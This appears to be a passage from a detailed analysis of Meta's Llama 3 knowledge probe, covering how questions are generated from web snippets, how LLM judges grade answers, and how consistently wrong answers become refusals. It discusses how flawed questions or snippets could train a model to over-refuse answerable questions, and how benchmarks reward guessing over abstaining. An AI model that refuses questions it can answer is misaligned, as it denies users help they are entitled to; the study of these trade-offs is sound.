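The question about "the author" says nothing about what Llama 3 knows, but a refusal does little harm there, because nobody could answer it without more information. The questions about the builder and the colour are worse. Llama 3 may be right both times, but its answers don't match the passage. If the judge marks them wrong, Meta ends up training the model to over-refuse. The colour question could arise even though Meta kept only the latest copy of each web page, because two different pages can describe the same bridge in different years. (A snippet can also simply be wrong, which is a problem for the grading steps.)

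Meta doesn't publish its question-writing prompt or mention any check on the questions. Bang and colleagues later generated a short-answer test from Wikipedia in much the same way, and they did check their questions. *Lost in Diffusion* reports that they used Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to write the questions and judge the answers. Their prompt asks for a question that has one answer and needs no additional information, and the model then checks that the reference text answers it. That check would reject a question about the footbridge's length, which the passage doesn't give, but would accept "According to the author, when did the bridge open?" because the passage gives the date. A developer can find such questions only by testing them without the passage.

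Calderon and colleagues filter their questions. Their pipeline, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, starts by selecting facts that are hard to guess, do not change over time, and are the only sensible way to complete the text before them. The model drafts and refines several questions about each fact, then tries to answer them using Google Search. If any question turns out to have several answers or to need clarification, the pipeline drops the fact. About 5,000 candidate facts shrank to roughly 2,200. The share of bad questions was smaller than the share of dropped facts, since one bad question was enough to drop a fact. But if Meta used Llama 3's questions unfiltered, a noticeable fraction were probably faulty.

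Even a sound question tests recall of a fact in only one direction. For example, it could ask who designed the Harlow Street footbridge or which footbridge Ada Marsh designed. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the models seem to have stored the link but had trouble producing it. The knowledge probe could therefore produce a refusal for one question about a fact even though Llama 3 can answer the reverse question correctly.

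### Other places where Meta turns training text into exercises

Meta often used snippets as raw material in the Llama 3 project. To get varied programming exercises, including some on unusual topics, it sampled random pieces of code and prompted the model to write problems inspired by them. It also converted mathematical pretraining text into questions and answers for fine-tuning.

To train Llama 3 to answer questions about long documents, Meta split texts from its pretraining mix into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version of the model write question-answer pairs about randomly chosen chunks. This begins much like the knowledge probe, but Meta then trained the model with the whole document in its prompt so that it would learn to find the relevant chunk. The probe measures what the model can answer without the text.

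The procedure most similar to the knowledge probe is what Meta calls backtranslation, which produced about 1.2 million dialogues about code. Llama 3 takes a code snippet from the pretraining data and writes, for example, an explanation of it. It then tries to rebuild the code from the explanation alone and grades the result against the original. As in the knowledge probe, Meta hides the source for one step and restores it for grading. But in backtranslation Meta keeps the highest-scoring examples, while the probe also uses the failures.

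### An earlier set of knowledge probing prompts

Li, Rawat and colleagues probed models' knowledge to build fine-tuning data before Meta did. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), they used what they called knowledge probing prompts on Google's T5 and PaLM models. They wanted a model to follow a passage when it was relevant to the question and otherwise to use what it had memorised. To train a model to use its memorised knowledge, they needed to know what it would answer without a passage.

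Before each new question, the researchers showed the model some worked examples, usually seven to ten, from which it was supposed to pick up when to abstain. To choose the examples, they tested questions on the model several times, with different worked examples each time. They put a question in the prompt with its answer if the model answered correctly in several of these tests, and with "I don't know" for T5 or a question mark for PaLM if it failed most of them. The PaLM prompts also began with an instruction to answer only the questions the model knew how to answer. One T5 prompt pairs a question about where the Hudson River ends with "The Atlantic Ocean", and a question about adding inverses to a monoid (a structure in algebra) with "I don't know".

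Some of the printed examples have the faults described above. One asks for the name of "the other HD channel" that Virgin Media could carry in the future, which is unclear without the passage the question presumably came from. It is labelled "I don't know", which treats a flaw in the question as a gap in the model's knowledge.

Like Meta, Li and colleagues used the model's own answers to decide what the training data should contain, and they had to build a different dataset for every model. But they tested only the questions in the prompt and relied on the model to abstain on the rest, whereas Meta samples and grades answers to every question. They also kept many wrong answers as training targets, because they wanted the fine-tuned model to stay consistent with its memory, right or wrong. In one dataset, wrong answers had two and a half times the weight of abstentions among the examples without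 a passage. Meta does not cite this work in its description of the probe, so the shared name may be a coincidence.

### Sampling the answers

Meta samples several responses to the question, but doesn't say how many or whether the prompt changes between them. Li and colleagues, by contrast, varied the worked examples to see whether a model's answer was stable. The number of responses matters for step 6, where Meta has to decide whether the answers are consistently wrong. Calderon and colleagues used eight responses per question, and Kang and colleagues used 12. The figure of 10 to 30 elsewhere in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is for rejection sampling, Meta's way of picking the best response to a prompt.

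Meta also leaves out the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If p is the probability the model gives to an answer at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

so a low temperature favours the likeliest answer. (Models apply this to each token, but for one-token answers it comes to the same thing.) Suppose Llama 3 gives 60% to a wrong name, 30% to the right one and 10% to a third. At temperature 1, ten samples have a 97% chance of including the right name at least once. At 0.2, the probability of the right name falls to about 3% per sample, and ten samples will include it only about a quarter of the time. The same model could thus look unsure of the answer at one setting and consistently wrong at another.

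The only temperatures Meta reports for generating post-training data are for multilingual rejection sampling. It used random values between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and 0.6 in the last, because higher values made responses more creative but also more likely to switch language unnaturally. That reasoning is sensible for writing good responses, but it doesn't show which temperature best reveals what a model knows.

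## Steps 4 and 5: grading answers for correctness and informativeness

In the footbridge example, Llama 3 answered "Ada Marsh" twice, "Thomas Reed" once and "I'm not sure" once. In step 4, Meta brings back the snippet and has Llama 3 grade each answer against it for correctness. In step 5, Llama 3 grades the same answers for informativeness.

### The correctness score

The judge's prompt presumably contains the question, an answer and the snippet. Meta doesn't say in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* whether the score is binary or on a scale.

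The judge compares the designer's name in the answer with the name in the passage, so it doesn't need to have learned who designed the bridge. An answer therefore counts as "correct" if it agrees with the passage, whether or not it is true.

Exact word matching would take less compute than a model judge, but it rejects many good answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 1,288 answers from eight models to questions about a passage. The best judge's verdicts correlated at 0.85 with these labels, compared with 0.22 for exact matching. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched the reference exactly, often because of trivial differences such as "93.5%" for "93.5".

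### The informativeness score

The correctness score may not distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. "Thomas Reed" and "I'm not sure" both fail to name Ada Marsh, so a judge might mark both incorrect, but only the first would mislead a user.

Meta doesn't define informativeness. The usual reading is that a response is informative if it commits to an answer, right or wrong, and two details support this. Meta mentions the snippet as a reference only in step 4, and a judge doesn't need the snippet to tell whether a response commits to an answer. The reading also fits step 6, which applies to responses that are both informative and incorrect. Informativeness could instead mean the amount of useful detail, but then a short wrong answer like "Thomas Reed" might score low and be missed in step 6.

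*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had already scored truthfulness and informativeness separately, using 817 questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. The paper therefore also scores answers as informative if they reduce the uncertainty the question raises.

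The TruthfulQA results show why answers should be graded for informativeness as well as correctness. With an ordinary prompt, 20% of answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were truthful, and 18% were both truthful and informative. A different prompt, which told the model to answer "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, raised the truthful share to 58%. But the share that was both truthful and informative rose only to 21%, so most of the gain came from responses that told the user little or nothing.

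The table shows the four combinations of Meta's two scores for the question "Who designed the Harlow Street footbridge?"

| Correctness | Informativeness | Invented response | What Llama 3 has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Informative | "Ada Marsh designed it." | Answered correctly from memory |
| Incorrect | Informative | "Thomas Reed designed it." | Given a plausible but wrong name |
| Correct | Uninformative | "It was the work of a designer." | Avoided the question |
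| Incorrect | Uninformative | "I'm not sure." | Declined to answer |

The last row assumes that the judge marks a response incorrect if it doesn't contain the answer given in the snippet. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, "I'm not sure" would count as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Under both rules, the informativeness score distinguishes "I'm not sure" from "Thomas Reed".

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues used 12 labels for informativeness, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and set the threshold for an informative answer at 0.5. A short answer scores 0.9, a vague one 0.2, and "I have no comment" 0.1 if the question has an answer. A guess that begins "I'm not sure" but then names a figure scores 0.7, so "I'm not sure, but I think it was Thomas Reed" is informative. If Meta's judge labeled such answers uninformative, the probe would miss wrong answers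 that come with a hedge.

Many evaluations combine the two scores in one label, as SimpleQA does. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) labels each response as correct, wrong or uninformative. An uninformative response repeats itself endlessly, contains nothing relevant or says that the model can't answer. Meta could probably have used a single label too, since the responses it wants for step 6 are the ones these schemes label as wrong.

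There is little evidence on how well models judge informativeness. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to do it, and its judgments matched human ones on 81–99% of answers, depending on which model had written them. But most answers were informative, so a judge could score well by calling every answer informative. On one set of long answers, doing that would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 86% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was also strongly biased towards calling longer answers informative. Llama 3 405B is a much stronger model, so it may have done better.

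### How often judges agree with people

There is far more evidence on correctness than on informativeness. Each of four 2026 papers compares human verdicts with those of a judge that had reference answers. *Why Don't You Know?* used factual questions with one answer, several answers or an unclear meaning, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* used ambiguous questions. The judge in *ListQA* graded each item in a list, and the judge in *Beyond Case Law* graded answers to legal questions.

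| Study | What the judge graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Answers to three types of factual question | 98–100% |
| *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* | 30 answers to ambiguous questions | 97% |
| *ListQA* | 3,313 items in lists | 92.8% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Answers to questions about statutes | 88.3% |

In *Beyond Case Law*, nearly all the disagreements were cases where the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted. This happened in 10.8% of cases, while the judge accepted an answer that people had rejected in only 0.9%. For example, it might reject an answer consistent with the reference but less specific. People had accepted about 28% of the answers that the judge marked incorrect. For the knowledge probe, that share matters more than overall agreement, because Meta builds refusals from answers marked incorrect. A model that gives a vague but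 true answer once may also give it in every sample.

Percentages can also make a poor judge look good. If people accept 90 of 100 answers and the judge accepts all 100, they agree 90% of the time even though the judge has caught no errors. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

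One study tested 13 judge models, several of them from Meta, on answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The judges were given reference answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored in the high 80s, while human graders scored 96 against their own majority vote. Llama 3 8B scored only 59, although it agreed with people on more than 80% of answers. Even the best judges could give a model an overall mark up to 5 points away from the human one. Many judges also sometimes rejected an answer identical to the reference.

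Small judges do worse on harder material. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B matched human grades on about 85% of 330 answers when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade, but on only 54% under a stricter standard. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 84% under the looser standard and 69% under the stricter one. None of these papers tests Llama 3.1 405B as a judge. If Meta used that model, it probably did at least as well as the 70B version.

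Most of these judges compared an answer with a short reference answer, but Llama 3 had to work from a whole passage. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, used a more similar setup. GPT-5.4 saw the relevant passages and graded the assistant's answers from 0 to 2. One grade was for groundedness, or how well the passages supported the answer, which is close to what step 4 measures. GPT-5.4's average groundedness grade nearly matched the human average (1.67 and 1.63), but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at 0.40 on a measure much like Scott's pi. GPT-5.4 graded correctness more generously than people did, averaging 1.44 to their 1.24, and agreement was just 0.14. Answers about policies leave more room for disagreement than names and dates do, but grading against a passage may still be less reliable than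 the figures for short references would lead one to expect.

### When one model writes, answers and grades

Judges sometimes favour their own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference and finds that it makes judgments less accurate. A judge may also rate its own responses highly because they are better, so the paper compares the judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same responses. Self-preference seems less of a problem when the judge has a reference, since a short answer such as a name either matches it or doesn't. Ho and colleagues tested for self-preference in short answers and found none. The models that both answered and judged included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

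False beliefs are a more serious concern because they can affect both the answer and the grade. A model with the false belief that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would give that answer in step 3 and could also mark it correct in step 4, even though the snippet gives Honolulu.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference answer that contradicts what they have learned. They replaced the true reference for each question with a false one. The judge then graded two answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Its task was to follow whichever reference it was given. Some false references were random and others were plausible. For a question about a goalkeeper, a random reference might name someone who never played football, and a plausible one might name a different goalkeeper. The table shows how often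 Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict.

| Questions | Kind of false reference | With the true reference | With the false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Random | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| General knowledge | Plausible | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Science | Random | 97.6% | 56.5% |
| Science | Plausible | 96.7% | 85.4% |

The large drops came mainly from the judge rejecting answers that matched an absurd reference. Snippets are rarely absurd, so the results for plausible references are a better guide to the knowledge probe. In the case most like the Chicago example, the answer matches what the judge has learned but contradicts the reference. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 5% of such answers to the general questions and 18% to the science questions, when it should have rejected them all. When the reference was true, it accepted 2% and 7% of the wrong answers. The conflict more than doubled this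 kind of error, though the judge still followed the reference most of the time.

Judges were more likely to disregard a false reference if it named a famous person, or if the question was about a fact that never changes. Models tend to have firm beliefs about these subjects, and some of those beliefs are wrong. The probe may therefore be weakest at catching common misconceptions about well-known subjects.

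Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues did this, the loss of accuracy on general questions fell from 37 to 23 points with random references, but only from 13 to 11 with plausible ones. They describe the drops as substantial for every judge they tested, but in their results GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points. This suggests that later models have largely overcome the problem, but Meta made its data in 2024 with an earlier model.

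These tests used a bare answer as the reference. A passage might be harder for a judge to disregard because it gives some context for the fact. But judges sometimes override a reference in ordinary use. The single error in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* occurred when the judge ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge.

Grading each answer several times would not solve this, because averaging over judges can't remove an error that they all make, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. Similarly, if Llama 3 misreads the passage when it writes the question, it may well misread it the same way when it grades the answers.

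### When the snippet is wrong or incomplete

Even a perfect judge would mark some true answers incorrect, because the snippet can be flawed. The table gives invented examples for the question "When did the Harlow Street footbridge open?"

| Snippet | Llama 3's answer | Likely result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misprints the year as 1913 | "1931" | Incorrect, though the answer is true |
| Misprints the year as 1913 | "1913" | Correct, though the answer is false |
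| Says only "in the 1930s" | "1931" | Unclear, since the snippet can't confirm the year |
| Gives 1931, while most other pages give 1932 | "1932" | Incorrect, even if the other pages are right |

Lee and colleagues' experiment also applies to the first row, because their judges graded true answers against false references. When the false references were plausible, Llama 3.1 70B marked the true answer incorrect 95% of the time on general questions and 82% on science questions. That was the right behaviour in their experiment, but in the knowledge probe it could teach Llama 3 to refuse a question it had answered correctly. A judge that always follows the snippet will catch more of the model's misconceptions but also reject every true answer the snippet contradicts.

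Leaving out the reference would probably be worse. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference, and that judges relying only on references mark down correct answers the references omit.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often the snippets were wrong, but even carefully prepared references contain errors. Ho and colleagues took 200 questions from four established datasets and removed 39 because the reference answer was incorrect, so their figures for judge reliability cover only the other 161. Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers check TruthfulQA, and the results suggested disagreement with 6–7% of the reference answers, though some of that came from the checkers' own mistakes.

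Web pages are probably less accurate than these datasets. Meta filtered its web text for quality and experimented with a classifier that predicts whether Wikipedia would cite a page. This filtering may remove some unreliable pages, but it doesn't check individual claims.

If Llama 3 gives the same answer every time and the snippet contradicts it, the snippet may be wrong, because the model could have learned its answer from hundreds of other pages that support it. Meta could have checked for this by comparing the snippet with other passages on the same subject, but it doesn't mention doing so.

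### The labelled data on sensitive topics

Wrong snippets do the most damage when many pages repeat the same false claim. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-3's answers included the claims that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. If a snippet contains one of these claims, the judge will mark a model's answer correct for repeating it and incorrect for contradicting it. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because a model trained on many copies of the claim may repeat it every time.

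To address such claims, Meta collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics. It doesn't give the size of the set or list the topics, though health and politics are likely ones. It also doesn't say whether the labels came from employees, contractors, outside specialists or a model, although in the same chapter it describes in some detail how human annotators helped teach Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines.

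The form of the labels is also unclear. A label could have been a verdict on whether a claim is true, a corrected answer (which would suit SFT), or a choice between two responses (which would suit DPO). Corrected answers could conflict with Meta's principle that post-training shouldn't add knowledge if Llama 3 had not already learned the correct claim. On widely discussed topics, it had probably learned both the correct claim and the false one.

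The labelled set would also leave most ordinary errors uncorrected, because it covers sensitive topics. The opening date of a footbridge is not a sensitive topic, and Meta describes no other way to correct a snippet with the wrong date.

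## Step 6: deciding which questions become refusals

In step 6, Meta uses the correctness and informativeness scores of the sampled answers to create training examples. Llama 3 writes a refusal for responses that are "consistently informative and incorrect across the generations", where "generations" means the sampled answers. Consistency can only be judged across several answers, so Meta presumably decides once per question, using all its answers.

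This rule covers only the questions that Llama 3 keeps getting wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't say what Meta does with questions that the model always or sometimes gets right.

### What the rule leaves open

A question that Llama 3 always answers correctly presumably goes into the training data with a correct answer. Two of Meta's remarks support this. Meta wants the model to answer only questions it has knowledge about, which implies that the model should keep answering those. Meta also describes the approach as generating data that brings the model's output into line with factual parts of the pretraining data, which refusals alone couldn't do.

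Meta also had a practical reason to keep the correct answers, since a dataset of only refusals might teach Llama 3 to refuse factual questions in general. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned to refuse selectively had trained on refusals for unfamiliar questions and answers for familiar ones. But the probe's data is only one part of Meta's fine-tuning data, and the other parts could supply answered questions. Meta probably kept the correct answers, though this is an inference.

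Meta says even less about mixed results. It wants the model to refuse questions the model is "unsure about", and a model that gets a question right half the time is unsure in any ordinary sense, yet the rule doesn't produce a refusal for that question. Meta could have dropped such questions, leaving the model to generalise from the clear cases. It could have used one of the correct answers as the target. Gekhman and colleagues' results favour this option, since the facts their model got right only some of the time made the best training examples. Or Meta could have written refusals, and lost the correct answers the model would sometimes have given.

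The choice of which questions become refusals could affect a lot of data. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the model gave both correct and incorrect answers to 40% of the questions. Li and colleagues gave a more specific rule for their earlier probing prompts, replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the model was wrong in most of the tests.

The rule also excludes questions that Llama 3 declines every time, probably deliberately, since the model already does what Meta wants. But if the model gives three wrong answers and one "I'm not sure", the question seems an obvious candidate for a refusal. On a strict reading, it doesn't get one, because not every answer is informative. Meta doesn't say whether "consistently" means every answer or, say, nine in ten.

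Meta also doesn't show any of the refusals. A fixed sentence would have taken less compute than having Llama 3 write each one, so Meta probably wanted refusals that varied in wording and fitted the question.

### Four questions worked through

The table applies the rule to four questions about the invented footbridge, with four sampled answers each. The details about its builder and length come from other invented snippets.

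| Question and answer in the snippet | Sampled answers | Scores | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? (1931) | "1931" four times | All correct and informative | Probably "It opened in 1931." |
| Which firm built it? (Pell and Sons) | "Corran Ironworks" four times | All incorrect and informative | "I don't know which firm built the Harlow Street footbridge." |
| How long is it? (48 metres) | "30 metres", "62 metres", "75 metres", "110 metres" | All incorrect and informative | "I'm not certain how long that footbridge is." |
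| Who designed it? (Ada Marsh) | "Ada Marsh", "Thomas Reed", "Ada Marsh", "I'm not sure" | Two correct, one incorrect and informative, one uninformative | Unknown |

Only the two refusals follow from what Meta states. Their wording is invented, and so are the answers and scores.

### Consistently wrong and confidently wrong

The rule can select questions that Llama 3 gets wrong without being confident. The model was confidently wrong about the builder, naming the same wrong firm every time. But when asked about the length, it gave four different answers, so it can't have assigned a high probability to any of them. The informativeness score shows only that each answer gave a specific length.

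Some methods for reducing hallucination check whether a model's answers agree with each other. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple one in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using the SimpleQA questions and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

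Such a check would probably catch the errors about the footbridge's length and miss the one about its builder. The knowledge probe catches both, because it compares the answers with the snippet. However, Cheang and colleagues found that refusals carried over well to new questions where the model had no real link between the subject and its wrong answer, and poorly where that link was strong. Scattered guesses are more typical of errors made without such a link. If the footbridge errors follow this pattern, the refusal about the length will help with other questions far more than the one about the builder.

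### Karpathy's reconstruction

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, demonstrates the procedure in his lecture video *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025). He has ChatGPT write three questions, with answers, about a paragraph on the ice hockey goalkeeper Dominik Hašek. He then asks Mistral 7B, a small open model, two of the questions three times each. When he asks which team Hašek played for, the model answers "Buffalo Sabres" every time, and Karpathy concludes that it probably knows this. When he asks how many Stanley Cups Hašek won, its answers include four and none, but never the correct number, two. Karpathy would add this question to the training data with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't know".

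Karpathy presents this as roughly what Meta does. It is a good introduction to the idea, but several details are his own. In his version, ChatGPT writes an answer key along with the questions, while Meta's list mentions only questions, and Meta uses the snippet for grading. Karpathy leaves out the informativeness score. He suggests asking three or five times, but Meta gives no number. He doesn't discuss mixed results either, so we can't tell from the video what Meta did with them.

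Karpathy expects the method to work because he presumes that the network has a neuron that becomes active when the model is uncertain. In his account, ordinary training data doesn't connect this neuron to the words "I don't know", but refusals on questions the model can't answer would. He thinks the results support this. Cheang and colleagues' results fit his explanation for scattered guesses, but not for false answers that the model recalls as if they were true. Meta also published no before-and-after comparison to support his claim that such training roughly fixes hallucination.

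### How the number of samples changes the result

Suppose Llama 3 answers a question correctly with probability p, and all its wrong answers are informative. If it gives k independent answers, the probability that none is correct is

(1 − p)^k

The table gives this probability for three values of k.

| Chance of a correct answer (p) | 5 samples | 10 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
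| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

Even with only five samples per question, Meta would almost never write a refusal for a question that the model usually gets right. Five samples are much less reliable for separating questions it never gets right from those it occasionally does. For example, Llama 3 might answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time, 300 correctly 20% of the time, and 300 never. With five samples each, Meta would write refusals for all 300 questions that the model never gets right and about 98 of those it gets right 20% of the time. About a quarter of the refusals would therefore be for partly known facts. With ten samples, that share would fall to about a tenth.

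An easily guessed question, such as whether the footbridge opened before 1950, will almost never lead to a refusal. A model that guesses at random is right half the time, so it gets all five samples wrong only 3% of the time.

The value of p depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) examines how small changes to a prompt affect methods for deciding when a model should abstain. In one set of multiple-choice results, a small model abstained on 32% of questions with the original prompt. Of two changes that only added blank space, one reduced the rate to 8% and the other left it at 32%. Shuffling the answer options reduced it to 7%.

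The knowledge probe uses open questions and a larger model, so the effect may be smaller. Still, Llama 3 could fail every time with one wording of a question and succeed with another. Sampling more answers to the same prompt would not reveal this, but rewording the prompt might.

### When grading errors cancel out

Sampling several answers protects the probe against some mistakes by the judge. Suppose Llama 3 answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers at random. The chance that the judge marks any one answer incorrect is

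0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

and the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.145⁵, or about 0.006%. Among 10,000 such questions, fewer than one would get a refusal.

Real errors may not be random. If the judge still rejects 5% of correct answers, but these all belong to the same 5% of questions, then about 500 of the 10,000 questions would get a refusal. This could happen if Llama 3 always gives those questions a true but less specific answer than the snippet's. The agreement rates that researchers report for judges don't show how much the errors cluster.

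A wrong snippet has the same effect as a clustered judging error, because Meta compares all the answers to a question against the same text. If 1% of the snippets had the relevant fact wrong, about 100 of the 10,000 questions would get refusals, and sampling more answers wouldn't prevent it.

Random errors do more harm when the judge accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 5% of them, and Llama 3 never gets a certain question right. The judge has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of five answers, and a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten. If one accepted answer is enough to prevent a refusal, sampling more answers leads to more missed refusals.

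Meta could have reduced this problem by still assigning a refusal when one answer in ten was accepted. The share of missed refusals would fall from 40% to about 9%. But a question that Llama 3 gets right one time in five would then get a refusal 38% of the time, up from 11%, even with a perfect judge. So the definition of "consistently" affects how many partly known questions the model learns to refuse.

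### The threshold for answering

Whether a refusal for a partly known question is a mistake depends on the cost of a wrong answer. In the scoring scheme that Wei and colleagues suggest, with c as the penalty for a wrong answer, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Refusing scores zero, so the model should answer only when p exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1. By that standard, all 98 refusals in the example with 1,000 questions are justified, since their p is only 20%. The other 202 questions with the same p should also have become refusals, but by chance did not.

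Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choose the threshold first. They propose adding an instruction to test questions that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a mistake. This is the same relationship with the terms rearranged. Their examples are thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (They print the middle penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3, and their 2026 paper uses 3.)

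The penalty can change which of two models looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table applies the penalties to those results.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if p is above | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
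|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The older model is ahead only if wrong answers carry little or no penalty. Even a penalty of 0.05 puts the newer model ahead. At a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by refusing every question, although neither was told about the penalty before answering.

In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt. The four models, all far more capable than Llama 3, abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many questions. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Their scores improved at both penalties when they abstained on questions where their two answers disagreed.

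Meta gives no value for c or t, but its rule implies a rough threshold. If "consistently" means every sample, a question has an even chance of getting a refusal when (1 − p)^k = 1/2, where p is the chance that a sampled answer is correct and k is the number of samples. The threshold for p is then about 13% with five samples and 7% with ten. These thresholds match penalties of only about 0.15 and 0.07, far below any that Kalai and colleagues use as examples. Meta's rule therefore seems to produce refusals mainly for questions the model rarely gets right, and taking more samples makes refusals even less likely.

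Meta's reluctance to write refusals for partly known questions is defensible. When p is zero, refusing is better than answering for any positive c, but for partly known questions Meta would first have to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

A strict rule also barely lowers benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has a better expected score than a refusal. Several of the nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, appear in Meta's summary of Llama 3's results. On such tests, a model loses points by refusing questions it would sometimes get right, but almost none by refusing those it would always get wrong. Meta doesn't say whether this influenced its rule.

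The trained model's threshold may differ from the rule's, because the model learns from the examples which questions to refuse. Meta's treatment of mixed results could move the threshold in either direction. Meta also doesn't mention training the model on this data with different stated penalties. If it didn't, the model would learn one general tendency to answer or refuse, and nothing in the data would make it more cautious about a drug dose than about a pub quiz question.

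## How the examples entered Llama 3.1's training, and what Meta's other documents add

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't say at which stage of training Meta added the knowledge probe's data, how much there was, or which of the three models Meta trained on it. But its description of the rest of post-training narrows down the possibilities and suggests several ways other training could have removed or outweighed the refusals.

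### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both

Meta most likely used the examples in SFT. It lists three main sources of SFT data: annotators' prompts with responses chosen by rejection sampling, synthetic data for specific capabilities, and small amounts of human-curated data. For the synthetic data, it refers readers to the part of the chapter that contains the knowledge probe. The examples also have the form SFT needs, since step 6 produces a single response to a question.

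Meta gives this breakdown of its SFT data:

| Category | Share of examples | Average tokens in the final response |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 317 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 302 |
| Code | 14.89% | 375 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 173 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 290 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 741 |

Factuality has no row of its own. The set's size may not be the reason, since long context has a row with only about one example in 900. Steerability, or how well a model follows a developer's instructions on things like tone and format, has no row either, and Meta says it collected its steerability preference data within general English. Meta also counts knowledge questions as general English in its preference data. The probe's examples are therefore probably in the general English row, though some may be in the exam-like one.

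If Meta weighted every response token equally in training, a refusal of about 15 tokens would count for about a twentieth as much as an average response of 310 tokens. Meta could have made up for this by repeating the refusals, as it did with some high-quality sources.

The probe's results would also suit DPO. For the question about who built the footbridge, the preferred response would be a refusal and the rejected one "Corran Ironworks". For the question about the opening date, the preferred response would be "1931" and the rejected one a refusal. For each pair, Meta's version of DPO minimises roughly

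−log σ(0.1 × (a − b)) + 0.2 × n

where a is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of DPO, b is the same for the rejected response, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the gap between the two responses widens. In the second, n is the negative log-probability of the preferred response, so this term works like a small amount of SFT on that response.

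Meta says its DPO data came primarily from the latest comparisons by human annotators, so it may have used other data too. It names each stage at which it used the steerability data, including SFT and DPO, but names none for the factuality data.

Even if Meta used the refusals only in SFT, the DPO that followed could have changed how often the model refused. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, published on the day of the release, Thomas Scialom, who led Llama 3's post-training, was asked how much of the improvement in post-training came from each kind of training. He gave all the credit to learning from human preferences.

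How those preferences affected refusals depends on how annotators treated answers they couldn't verify from memory. Suppose one response says Thomas Reed designed the footbridge and another says the model doesn't know. An annotator who looks it up should prefer the refusal, but one who doesn't might prefer the name, and that pair would train the model not to refuse. Annotators could also edit the response they preferred. If an annotator changed "Thomas Reed" to "Ada Marsh" and Meta trained on the edited version, the model would learn a fact it lacked, contrary to Meta's principle. Meta doesn't report how it instructed annotators to handle such cases.

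### Six rounds with a changing model

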